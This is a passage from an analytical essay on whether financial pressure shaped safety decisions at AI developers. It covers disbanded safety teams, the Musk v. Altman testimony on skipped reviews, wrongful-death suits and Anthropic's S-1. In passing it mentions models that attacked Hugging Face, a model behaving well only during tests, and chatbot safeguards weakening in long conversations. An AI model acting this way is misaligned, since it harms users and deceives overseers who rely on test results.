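California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of advanced AI developers from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

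The act does not protect a published essay like Robinson's or Hitzig's. It also does not cover a report that managers shortened a test for financial reasons, unless the shorter test created a catastrophic danger or broke the law. But from 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports made under the act, with names removed, which could eventually give outsiders a rough count of complaints from people who never resigned.

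Securities law is more useful for complaints about money. Companies cannot legally stop employees from reporting possible violations to the SEC, and federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A manager who cut safety tests short and then told investors they were complete might be committing such fraud. More AI researchers will gain this protection as developers list their shares, but their reports will usually reach regulators long before they reach the public.

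### Comparison with ordinary turnover

Fast-growing technology companies lose many staff every year. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 67% of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 80% at Anthropic and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18% a year, Anthropic 11% and Meta 20%. OpenAI therefore loses people faster than Anthropic, but no faster than Meta, which is large and profitable.

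At an ordinary turnover rate of 18% a year, a safety team of 30 at OpenAI would lose five or six people annually. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to 16. If each person had an independent 18% chance of leaving, the odds of losing 14 or more in a year would be about 3 in 10,000. The departures were not independent, since people tend to follow their managers out, and the count came from a critic. Even so, ordinary turnover is a poor explanation for a loss that large. Something was driving safety staff away, although we can't tell what it was from the number alone.

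Few departures come with a public explanation. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees by mid-2025, so at 18% annual turnover more than 500 would leave each year, but the table lists only seven OpenAI departures over two and a half years. Most people leave quietly, for a better job or a rest. People who quit because they found a company too cautious have little reason to explain their decision publicly.

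Some departing staff were fired, which gives both sides a motive to slant their accounts. In February 2026 KFGO relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false." Erotica might have brought in paying users, so the case could be evidence of financial pressure, but an outsider can't use it without knowing which account is true.

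### People who stay

The people who stay often agree with those who leave about the danger of AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that the company was trying its best. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's exit is therefore poor evidence that he knew of a danger his colleagues had missed. He seems to have differed from Hubinger mainly over whether to keep working at Anthropic.

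In October 2026 the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that the work of safety-minded researchers inside these companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, though he accepted that insiders have more information and resources for doing good. Staff who disagree believe that the race will continue without them and that they can at least make their own part of it safer.

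If many researchers take Bengio's advice and leave, outsiders will probably get many first-hand accounts at first, but fewer insiders will then remain to notice or object when a test is shortened. If they stay, more of the evidence will come from joint letters and complaints to regulators, which tend to be less detailed than personal essays.

Bengio's essay could also affect the reasons people give for resigning. He wrote that chief executives face constraints "from shareholders, from profit incentives" and from the race. He runs a non-profit that wants to hire the people he is addressing. Some of them may repeat his explanation because they found it persuasive, without having seen a financial decision themselves. A later resignation letter that blames shareholders will be better evidence if it includes a detail Bengio could not have supplied, such as the date a manager cancelled a test.

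## Safety teams that were disbanded or reorganised

When Jan Leike and Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, the company closed the teams they had led. News reports said it had "disbanded" them, but journalists use that word for at least four different kinds of change.

| Change | What it means | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Job cuts | People lose their jobs | Quite a lot, from layoff notices, company announcements and posts by former staff |
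| Reassignment | People stay at the company but join other teams | That the team has gone, but seldom what its members now do |
| Moving the work | Product or research teams take over the safety tests | Mostly what the company says about it |
| Loss of an owner | Nobody is responsible for the whole risk and able to object to a launch | Job titles and reporting lines, but rarely whether anyone could have stopped a launch |

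A single reorganisation can involve all four changes. Only job cuts save much money, so one would expect them from a company running out of cash. The other three save almost nothing but could make it easier to launch on time.

### Cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Twitter is the clearest case of a company cutting safety staff while it was short of money. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 left it with about $13 billion of new debt. A week later, it laid off about half of its roughly 7,500 employees. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day.

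The layoffs removed all but one member of a team that studied the ethics of Twitter's algorithms. The much larger trust and safety department, which dealt with harmful posts, lost only about 15% of its staff, according to its head at the time, Yoel Roth. A shortage of cash explains why Twitter cut so many jobs, but not why the ethics team lost a much larger share of its staff. Musk might have closed that team even if Twitter had had enough cash for another year.

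Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft then laid off the rest as part of 10,000 job cuts, just under 5% of its workforce. Platformer had a recording of a meeting that October in which a vice-president, John Montgomery, said top executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed." He also said more of the ethics work would move into product teams.

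Microsoft had made more than $70 billion in profit the previous year, so it had little need to save the seven salaries. Montgomery's remark suggests that the reasons had to do with racing or the product. Microsoft also kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. That May, it said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. Seven people would have been about 6% of the full-time group, close to the share of jobs that Microsoft cut across the company.

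Layoffs had already shrunk Meta's Responsible AI team by November 2023, when The Information reported that Meta was splitting up the team and moving most of its members to generative AI products. Meta had cut its total workforce by about 24% in a year, and the layoffs may have been about costs. The later split probably wasn't, because by then Meta was earning more than $11 billion a quarter.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. The same week it laid off staff who reviewed new products for privacy and other risks, more than 100 of them according to The New York Times, and said that automated checks could do more of their work. Their work had included raising objections before launch. Meta was taking in more than $50 billion a quarter, so this looks like ordinary cost-cutting by a company that was not short of money.

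Google's closest example is from 2024, when it broke up a team that reviewed new AI products and later moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind to put them closer to where it builds its models. At xAI, several members of a small safety team left around the start of 2026, and an anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" there. Musk, who runs xAI, replied that safety was everyone's job. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but Musk's reply doesn't really contradict the claim that xAI had no working safety team.

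### How to compare a safety cut with a company-wide cut

A fair comparison has to account for staff cuts across the company and for people who left the safety team but still do safety work in other teams. Suppose a firm cuts its staff by 10% and its safety team shrinks from 50 people to 35. The team has lost 30% of its members, three times the company's rate, so it appears to have been singled out. But if 12 of the 15 who left still do safety work elsewhere in the firm, the number of people doing that work has fallen by only three, or 6%, which is less than the company-wide cut.

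The answer also depends on how much of their time the 12 spend on safety work. If they spend half of it on ordinary product work, they are equivalent to six full-time safety staff, and the firm has the equivalent of 41 in total, a fall of 18%.

Some of the 12 may also leave later. 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the Financial Times's August article about OpenAI, describes a pattern of executives moving to new or vaguely defined roles before leaving the company. For example, Joshua Achiam led a team that OpenAI closed in February 2026, then became the company's "chief futurist" and had left by August. An investigator who counted him as reassigned in February would have had to update the entry six months later.

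Outsiders rarely have the numbers for this calculation. Private companies don't have to publish their headcount, and listed companies usually give a total without saying how many people work on safety. Companies also define safety work differently. One might count everyone who removes spam, while another counts only people who study catastrophic risks.

There are some substitutes:

- **Professional profiles.** The newsletter Obsolete learned from a LinkedIn post in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stopped leading OpenAI's preparedness team weeks earlier. People update their profiles late, and some never do.
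- **Layoff notices.** American law requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, and the notices sometimes list job titles. They don't cover people who move to another team.
- **Author lists.** Names on system cards and safety papers show who did the work, but often months after they did it.
- **Job advertisements.** In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares. That is hard to square with an attempt to save money on the team at the time, though a company can advertise a job and later change its mind.
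- **Counts by former staff.** By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell by almost half while the company as a whole was growing. He told Fortune that people were "sort of individually giving up," so this was probably a real loss of safety work and not a reshuffle.

### OpenAI's closed teams and the promised computing power

In 2023 OpenAI stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying current models safely, Preparedness assessed models for serious risks, and Superalignment studied how to control AI that is smarter than people.

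When OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, spread over four years. Later accounts, including The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), shorten this to 20% of the company's computing power, which is a much bigger promise. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled the amount every year, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. Even if the team received 20 units each year, it would get 80 units, or about 5% of the total.

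The team apparently got much less than it expected. Fortune (2024) wrote that OpenAI had failed to provide the promised computing power. Fortune's original investigation, citing about half a dozen people, reported that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. They also said that OpenAI had never made clear how to count the 20%. It could have meant equal amounts every year, or mostly in the fourth year. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so nobody can check whether it would have kept the promise by providing most of the computing power later.

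This is good evidence that the team ranked below other users of OpenAI's chips, which fits Leike's complaint about "shiny products." It is weaker evidence of financial pressure, because advanced chips were scarce in 2023 and early 2024 and another year's funding might not have bought many more of them. Managers would still have had to choose between safety research, running ChatGPT and training the next model.

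OpenAI moved the remaining members into its wider research groups. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee less than ten days later and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Altman initially sat on the committee but had left by September.

Brundage's AGI readiness team closed when he resigned that October, and other departments took in its staff. No source gives the number of staff, so it's impossible to tell how much of their work continued.

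The mission alignment team, which Achiam led, is a more doubtful addition to the list of closed safety teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had transferred all seven members to other teams. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, described it as a group that kept AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values," and The Next Web called it the successor to Superalignment. But Data Phoenix quotes OpenAI's description of the team as "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission," which sounds closer to communications than to safety research. A company has an interest in making a closed team sound unimportant, but seven people could not have replaced the superalignment team.

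### The preparedness dispute

OpenAI reorganised its safety work twice in July 2026. Early in the month, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job grew to cover both research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. The Financial Times reported on August 15 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July.

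Both sides accept most of the facts. Different senior staff are now responsible for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI told Engadget that these leaders all report to Jain, "our head of safety." Dylan Scandinaro no longer runs preparedness and, according to the Financial Times's sources, now studies the safety of AI that can improve itself. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody appears to have lost a job. The next day, she added OpenAI's denial to the article and admitted there that she should have asked the company for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

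Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team depends on what "team" means. Moving its work into existing teams ended it as a group of people who share a manager and a purpose, though it still exists if a team is just a set of people doing a certain job. We can't tell from OpenAI's statement that it has "not disbanded the Preparedness team" whether anyone below Jain still compares all the dangers of a new model.

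Some of the change also predated the August headlines. By April 2025 the team had lost two heads in nine months, Candela and his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, whom OpenAI moved to other work in July 2024. That April, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was spread across several teams. Scandinaro may therefore have been coordinating people who mostly worked for other managers. If so, removing the job changed less than the word "disbanded" implies.

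The claim that OpenAI itself tied the change to its planned share offering seems to have come from a misreading. Here is how the link developed:

1. On August 14, Axios described the departures of several executives as a clear-out ahead of the IPO. It did not mention the preparedness team.
2. On August 15, the Financial Times covered the team, the departures and the IPO in one article. In 凤凰网科技's summary, OpenAI described the *executive departures* as part of streamlining before the IPO. That sentence comes directly after the paragraph about preparedness.
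3. On August 17, Engadget wrote that OpenAI had used the word "streamlining" for "staff cuts," and Constantin's article applied it to the splitting of the team.
4. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* called the change the latest shake-up of safety teams as OpenAI "heads towards an IPO," which was the writer's own framing.

An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), then combined the closure and the IPO in an AI-generated summary. The later sources mostly repeat the Financial Times, which apparently quoted OpenAI on a different subject, so a reader who found all five might mistake them for independent evidence of a financial motive.

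OpenAI justified the change as closer integration with model development. Chen's memo, which WIRED saw, gives some context for the earlier merger. He wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn." Altman had also told staff to drop side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT and on competing with Anthropic for business customers. Both statements point to product reasoning or racing competitors.

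Saving money is a poor explanation for breaking up the catastrophic-risk team. Even if the team had 50 people who cost $2 million each, closing it would have saved $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026. It is more plausible that OpenAI wanted to look orderly to investors. One large shareholder told the Financial Times that tidying up an organisation before a listing was not unusual. But other investors were worried about the turnover, and breaking up the team weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face was unlikely to reassure them.

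The timing adds little evidence of financial pressure. OpenAI had reorganised itself about five times by mid-August, according to 龙, or roughly once every six weeks. At that rate, some change to a safety team was likely to fall close to any step towards an IPO.

### Embedding safety staff in product teams

Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. There is a good case for this. A safety researcher working with the people who train a model can get them to change the training data when a problem first appears, while a separate team that sees the finished model can only ask for a delay. If the company launches something every month, that team will either hold up every launch or learn to approve launches quickly.

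Separate teams can also be easy to ignore. Platformer reported that Microsoft's ethics team warned that an image generator could harm artists, and that Microsoft began testing the generator without the team's proposed fixes. The superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of resources but still could not get the chips it asked for.

Critics reply that embedded staff have less independence. A researcher who thinks a model needs another month of tests may have to persuade a manager whose job is to launch it on time, and who may also have a revenue target. A reorganisation with no financial cause can therefore make later safety decisions more sensitive to financial pressure, because nobody outside the product team can resist that pressure.

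A company can try to get both benefits by putting safety staff in product teams while someone else judges the results. OpenAI formally has a version of this arrangement. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders decide. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in April 2025, and the spokesperson told Obsolete that she was in effect running all of the company's safety governance. If anyone below the top executives could object to a launch then, it was probably Agarwal and not the head of preparedness.

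Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, the same month as the preparedness change, but her exit got far less attention. Her exit may have mattered less than it seems, because the group's chair was supposed to rotate every year and she could already have handed over the role. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't name the group's members, so outsiders can't easily tell whether she was still chair.

OpenAI's later decisions are better evidence than its organisation chart. The company halted part of its work on Astra about a week after it changed the preparedness team, and in September Jain explained why GPT-6.1 Astra was not reliable enough to release. So safety concerns could still stop a model under the new structure. But Altman publicly supported the Astra pause, and there is no sign that he opposed shelving GPT-6.1, so neither case shows whether Jain could stop a launch that Altman wanted.

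## Lawsuits and sworn testimony

In spring 2026, former OpenAI executives and directors testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They testified about an earlier dispute over whether Altman had tried to skip a safety review. Lawsuits can force the release of evidence that no company would choose to publish, but the people who select that evidence are trying to win a case.

### What discovery brings out

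In discovery, each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, including embarrassing ones, though it can usually withhold confidential advice from its lawyers. Witnesses also give depositions, which are recorded interviews under oath before the trial. Knowingly lying in one is a crime, so a deposition deserves more trust than a press statement.

Musk's case produced a lot of this material. A column from The Verge, reproduced by techyes (2026), reports that the court unsealed thousands of pages before the trial, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Mira Murati and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Emails, diary entries and text messages came out at the trial, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

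The public still sees only what lawyers choose to show. A collection on Hugging Face lists which side offered each exhibit. OpenAI's lawyers offered a 2015 email in which Musk suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. The email helped their case but has nothing to do with safety testing. Musk's lawyers used the private diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wondered in 2017 what would "take me to $1B." OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking and published longer extracts. Some exhibits are also partly redacted.

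A settlement can end a lawsuit before the public learns much. Musk tried to settle with Brockman days before the trial, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. If the whole case had settled, the jury would not have heard the testimony about safety reviews.

### What Musk had to prove

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was purely a nonprofit. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of unjustly enriching themselves and of breach of charitable trust, which means using charitable assets for another purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, he dropped his fraud claims days before the trial began on April 27.

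According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and the company's 2025 conversion to a for-profit reversed.

None of this required proof that OpenAI had released an unsafe model. Safety came up because it was part of OpenAI's charitable mission and because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was dishonest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers tried to keep the subject out, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (SecurityWeek, *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*). She also refused to let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about AI safety (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026).

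### Murati's deposition

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need the board's review. She said no when asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth.

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) describes how Murati reached that view. After speaking with Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon and Altman were saying was "not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

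Murati knew firsthand that the two men had given her different accounts. She did not necessarily know what the lawyers had told Altman, so her testimony does not rule out that he misunderstood them. A message written at the time from Kwon to Altman would be better evidence on that point.

The Wall Street Journal had already published this story in March 2025, in an extract from a book by Keach Hagey. The extract said it happened with GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. In her deposition, Murati gave the account under oath and by name, but this may not be independent confirmation, because she could have been one of Hagey's sources.

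In her video deposition, described in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, former director Helen Toner said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without the safety board's review, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. If she and Murati meant the same model, they disagree about whether the review happened. Toner may not have known about a review that Murati arranged, or it may have come after the release. The testimony is therefore better evidence that Altman wanted to skip a review than that OpenAI skipped one.

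The witnesses had different reasons to help or hurt Altman:

| Witness | Testimony about safety or oversight | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Altman wrongly said the lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Runs a rival company, but wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 |
| Helen Toner | GPT-4 Turbo had no safety board review, and Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without the board's approval | Voted to fire Altman |
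| Shivon Zilis | Directors were extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them | Works for Musk and has four children with him |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI moved from research towards products and closed safety teams | Left after her own team closed |
| David Schizer | A nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips reviews and lies about it | Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000 |

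Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, had no first-hand knowledge of the reviews. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without one. Schizer answered on that assumption, so his testimony is not evidence that it happened.

Several of the complaints about Altman's honesty also had a common source. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Sutskever said in his deposition that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati, so he, Murati and the directors who read his memo are not independent witnesses.

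### OpenAI's answer

In the reported testimony, Altman rejected these descriptions of him only in general terms. When asked about four witnesses who had testified that he lied to or misled people, he said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He attributed his 2023 firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told jurors that the documents and every other important witness supported Altman over Musk.

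Some of Murati's testimony helps Altman. She said her criticism was "completely management related," and in 2023 she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his firing. A witness trying only to damage a competitor would probably have left that out. This makes her claim that Altman misled her more believable, but it also suggests that she did not consider the episode a reason to remove him.

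### What the verdict decided

On May 18 the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had filed the case in August 2024, and the defendants argued that the three-year deadline had passed because OpenAI had spent his donations long before. Musk said he only realised in late 2022 that they had breached the trust. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft.

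Fortune (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether Altman had lied to Murati. The disputed reviews had no bearing on the deadline, so the verdict would have been the same whether or not her testimony was true.

Both sides could easily overstate the result. The court did not approve OpenAI's safety reviews, even if headlines say it cleared the company. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but the jury did not find that they had. He said he would appeal, but an appeal would mostly be about the deadline, so it would bring new testimony only if it led to another trial.

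### Whether the testimony connects safety to money

Altman testified at the trial that Musk had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million, which left OpenAI with very little time before it ran out of cash. Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, but Altman said the mission needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions. After Musk left in 2018, the directors approved a for-profit subsidiary that could sell shares to investors.

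Altman had a reason to emphasise the shortage, since his defence was that only a for-profit could raise enough to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). His claim is still plausible, because the donations came to only $20 million a year. Another year of such small donations would probably have delayed the new structure rather than prevented it.

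Creating a subsidiary may have affected later safety decisions, though it is not one itself. Former director Natasha McCauley testified that the nonprofit had been "structured to resist pressure from investors," but a shortage of cash in 2018 led OpenAI to bring investors in.

The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo does not show financial pressure. In January 2023, Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion, so OpenAI was not about to run out of money that autumn. OpenAI announced the model at its first developer conference on November 6, and a review could have threatened that date. Altman may also have thought that a variant of GPT-4 did not need a full review, which would be a judgment about the product rather than about money. One possible financial motive is the sale of employees' shares that OpenAI was then arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion, but no reported testimony connects the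 sale with the review.

Campbell testified that OpenAI had turned towards products, but this testimony, like Leike's complaint about "shiny products", doesn't establish why. Musk's lawyers also pointed to Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI, worth more than $1.65 billion in total. Those stakes could have influenced what OpenAI bought, but they gave him no obvious reason to skip a safety review. Altman said he had disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate.

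A document ordering staff to skip tests to secure an investor's payment would have helped Musk's lawyers. A week before the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" of any kind. The absence of such a document is weak evidence that money played no part. Suppose money was the motive, and there was a 20% chance that someone had written this down and a 50% chance that the lawyers would then find the document and show it in court. There would still be a 90% chance that no such document was shown. These figures are invented. The judge's limits on safety evidence made such a document even less likely to appear.

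Nothing in the reported testimony ties a particular safety decision to a need for money. A wish to move quickly better explains the attempt to skip the review, although nobody seems to have asked Altman under oath why he wanted to skip it.

### The wrongful-death suits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The complaints allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market and compressed months of safety testing into one week.

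A complaint is one side's account of what it hopes to prove. Lawyers need a reasonable basis for the claims in it, but they usually write it before seeing the company's documents. The main claims about GPT-4o's launch therefore need separate support.

| Allegation | Public evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compressed the tests into a week | The Washington Post's sources said so in 2024 | The original test plan and the results |
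| Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google | Press reports that executives wanted to launch before Google's conference | Messages that set the date |
| The rush raised OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion | The valuation did rise by that much | Evidence that managers chose the date for investors |
| Longer testing would have prevented harm | OpenAI said in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Proof that the skipped work would have found this |

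The one-week figure had been public for a year when the Raines sued, so the complaint may simply repeat it. The allegation about valuation comes closest to a claim of financial pressure, but it describes the $300 billion valuation OpenAI reached more than ten months after the launch. Many other things could have raised the company's value by then.

OpenAI denied responsibility for Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use.

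Discovery in these cases could reveal more about testing than it did in Musk's case, because the plaintiffs say that inadequate testing contributed to the deaths. Their lawyers can ask for the test schedule, staff objections and the reason managers chose the date. But many such cases settle, as when Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several suits by families over harm to teenagers.

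### Meta's chatbots

Internal messages from a lawsuit against Meta show executives overruling safety staff on an AI product. New Mexico filed them in its suit over harm to children on Meta's platforms, and Reuters reported on them in January 2026. In early 2024, safety staff objected to chatbots that could hold romantic conversations with minors. According to the messages, Mark Zuckerberg wanted looser limits than staff had proposed and rejected controls that would have let parents turn the chatbots off.

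Reuters noted that the filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, so the evidence is what employees said he had decided. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed he had directed that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users.

Whoever is right, Meta was too profitable to need the revenue. It may have wanted people to spend more time with its chatbots, but having enough cash for another year would not have changed that.

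### Evidence that regulators and courts may still obtain

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also collecting evidence. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

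The answers could show whether the companies' public claims about safety matched what their staff knew. Investigators could also ask executives under oath why they shortened a test or delayed a safeguard. But the FTC doesn't need to prove a financial motive to show that a company misled customers, so it might never ask about the reasons for those decisions.

The public may not see the answers either. The FTC generally keeps evidence from its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, and a settlement usually includes only a short list of allegations, which the company doesn't have to admit. The Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its Pentagon contract, which is another reason to look for the documents behind anything the agency alleges.

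On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models, relying on California's law against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the danger.

If this suit reaches discovery, lawyers could ask five developers with very different finances the same questions. For example, they could ask each company for board papers that estimate the cost of delaying a model. If Google and Meta shortened tests as often as the developers that depend on investors, a shortage of money would be a poor explanation for the practice.

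A judge could dismiss the suit before any developer hands over a document, because California allows private plaintiffs to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes count staff time it had to divert to deal with the practice as such a loss, but the companies will probably argue that these nonprofits have not met the requirement.

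## Securities filings and disclosures required by law

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish detailed information whether or not anyone sues it, while a lawsuit brings out internal documents only if it reaches discovery. Investors can also claim damages if the company gets something important wrong in what it publishes. Anthropic's S-1 and its November amendments are therefore a good place to see what a developer tells investors about the cost of safety.

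### What an S-1 must contain and who is liable

In an S-1, a company describes its business, main risks, legal disputes, executive pay and dealings with insiders. It also provides audited accounts, an explanation of its results and a plan for the money it raises, and it attaches its important contracts. It can black out contract terms that would help competitors, as long as they aren't important to investors. SEC staff read the filing and send questions, but they don't vouch for the answers. Anthropic states on the cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its prospectus, the part of the S-1 that goes to investors.

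Investors who sue under the Securities Act of 1933 over an important error or omission in a company's filing don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences. Its directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they can show they investigated carefully. Rijo counted 22 such banks on the cover of Anthropic's filing.

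Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If the price fell to $43 because a hidden safety problem became public, an investor who had bought a million shares in the offering could claim up to $40 million.

Disclosure rules encourage companies to warn of as many risks as they can. A company that warned of an event can argue that investors bought the shares knowing the risk, while a warning about something that never happens does it almost no harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, puts the risk section at about 30% of the filing. Anthropic even warned that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation."

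A warning in a securities filing is weak evidence that the company expects the event. Nearly any AI developer's lawyers would include a line saying that safety work could hurt revenue, whether or not its managers planned to do much of it, so the line's likelihood ratio for such plans is close to one. The State of AI gives these warnings more weight because managers are legally liable for what they say they believe could go wrong. That liability is a good reason to think managers consider the event possible, but they can truthfully write "could" whether they think the chance is one in a thousand or one in two.

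Statements about the past are better evidence than warnings about what might happen. A company can't report a delay that never happened just as a precaution, and it takes a legal risk if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for saying that its risks had not materially changed when its staff had already found a flaw that exposed users' data. Changes between versions of a filing are also useful, because somebody had to decide that the old wording was no longer good enough.

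### What Anthropic told investors about the cost of safety

Anthropic warned that its safety measures may slow its progress relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). For the reasons above, this warning is little help in estimating how much revenue Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as a refusal to slow down on its own. On his reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wanted the whole industry to adopt the rest of its proposals for slower development. He also wrote that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. If so, the most lucrative part of the plan is also one of the most dangerous, and caution there would be expensive.

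Safety also helps Anthropic sell its products. The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had long been a cheap way for the company to stand out from its competitors. Business customers also want models that don't leak data or act without permission. Safety spending may therefore bring in more in sales than it costs, and a company under financial pressure would have no reason to cut spending that does. Work on dangers that customers never see, such as a model that behaves well only during tests, is more likely to be cut.

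As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' interests, which could help protect safety work. The company warned investors that this duty may conflict with its financial performance. That warning makes it harder for a shareholder to complain later that directors sacrificed profit for safety.

The duty mostly permits the directors to put safety first and is much weaker as a way to force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A large fund could easily afford that, but a worried customer or researcher with fewer shares can't sue. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

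### The delayed training run

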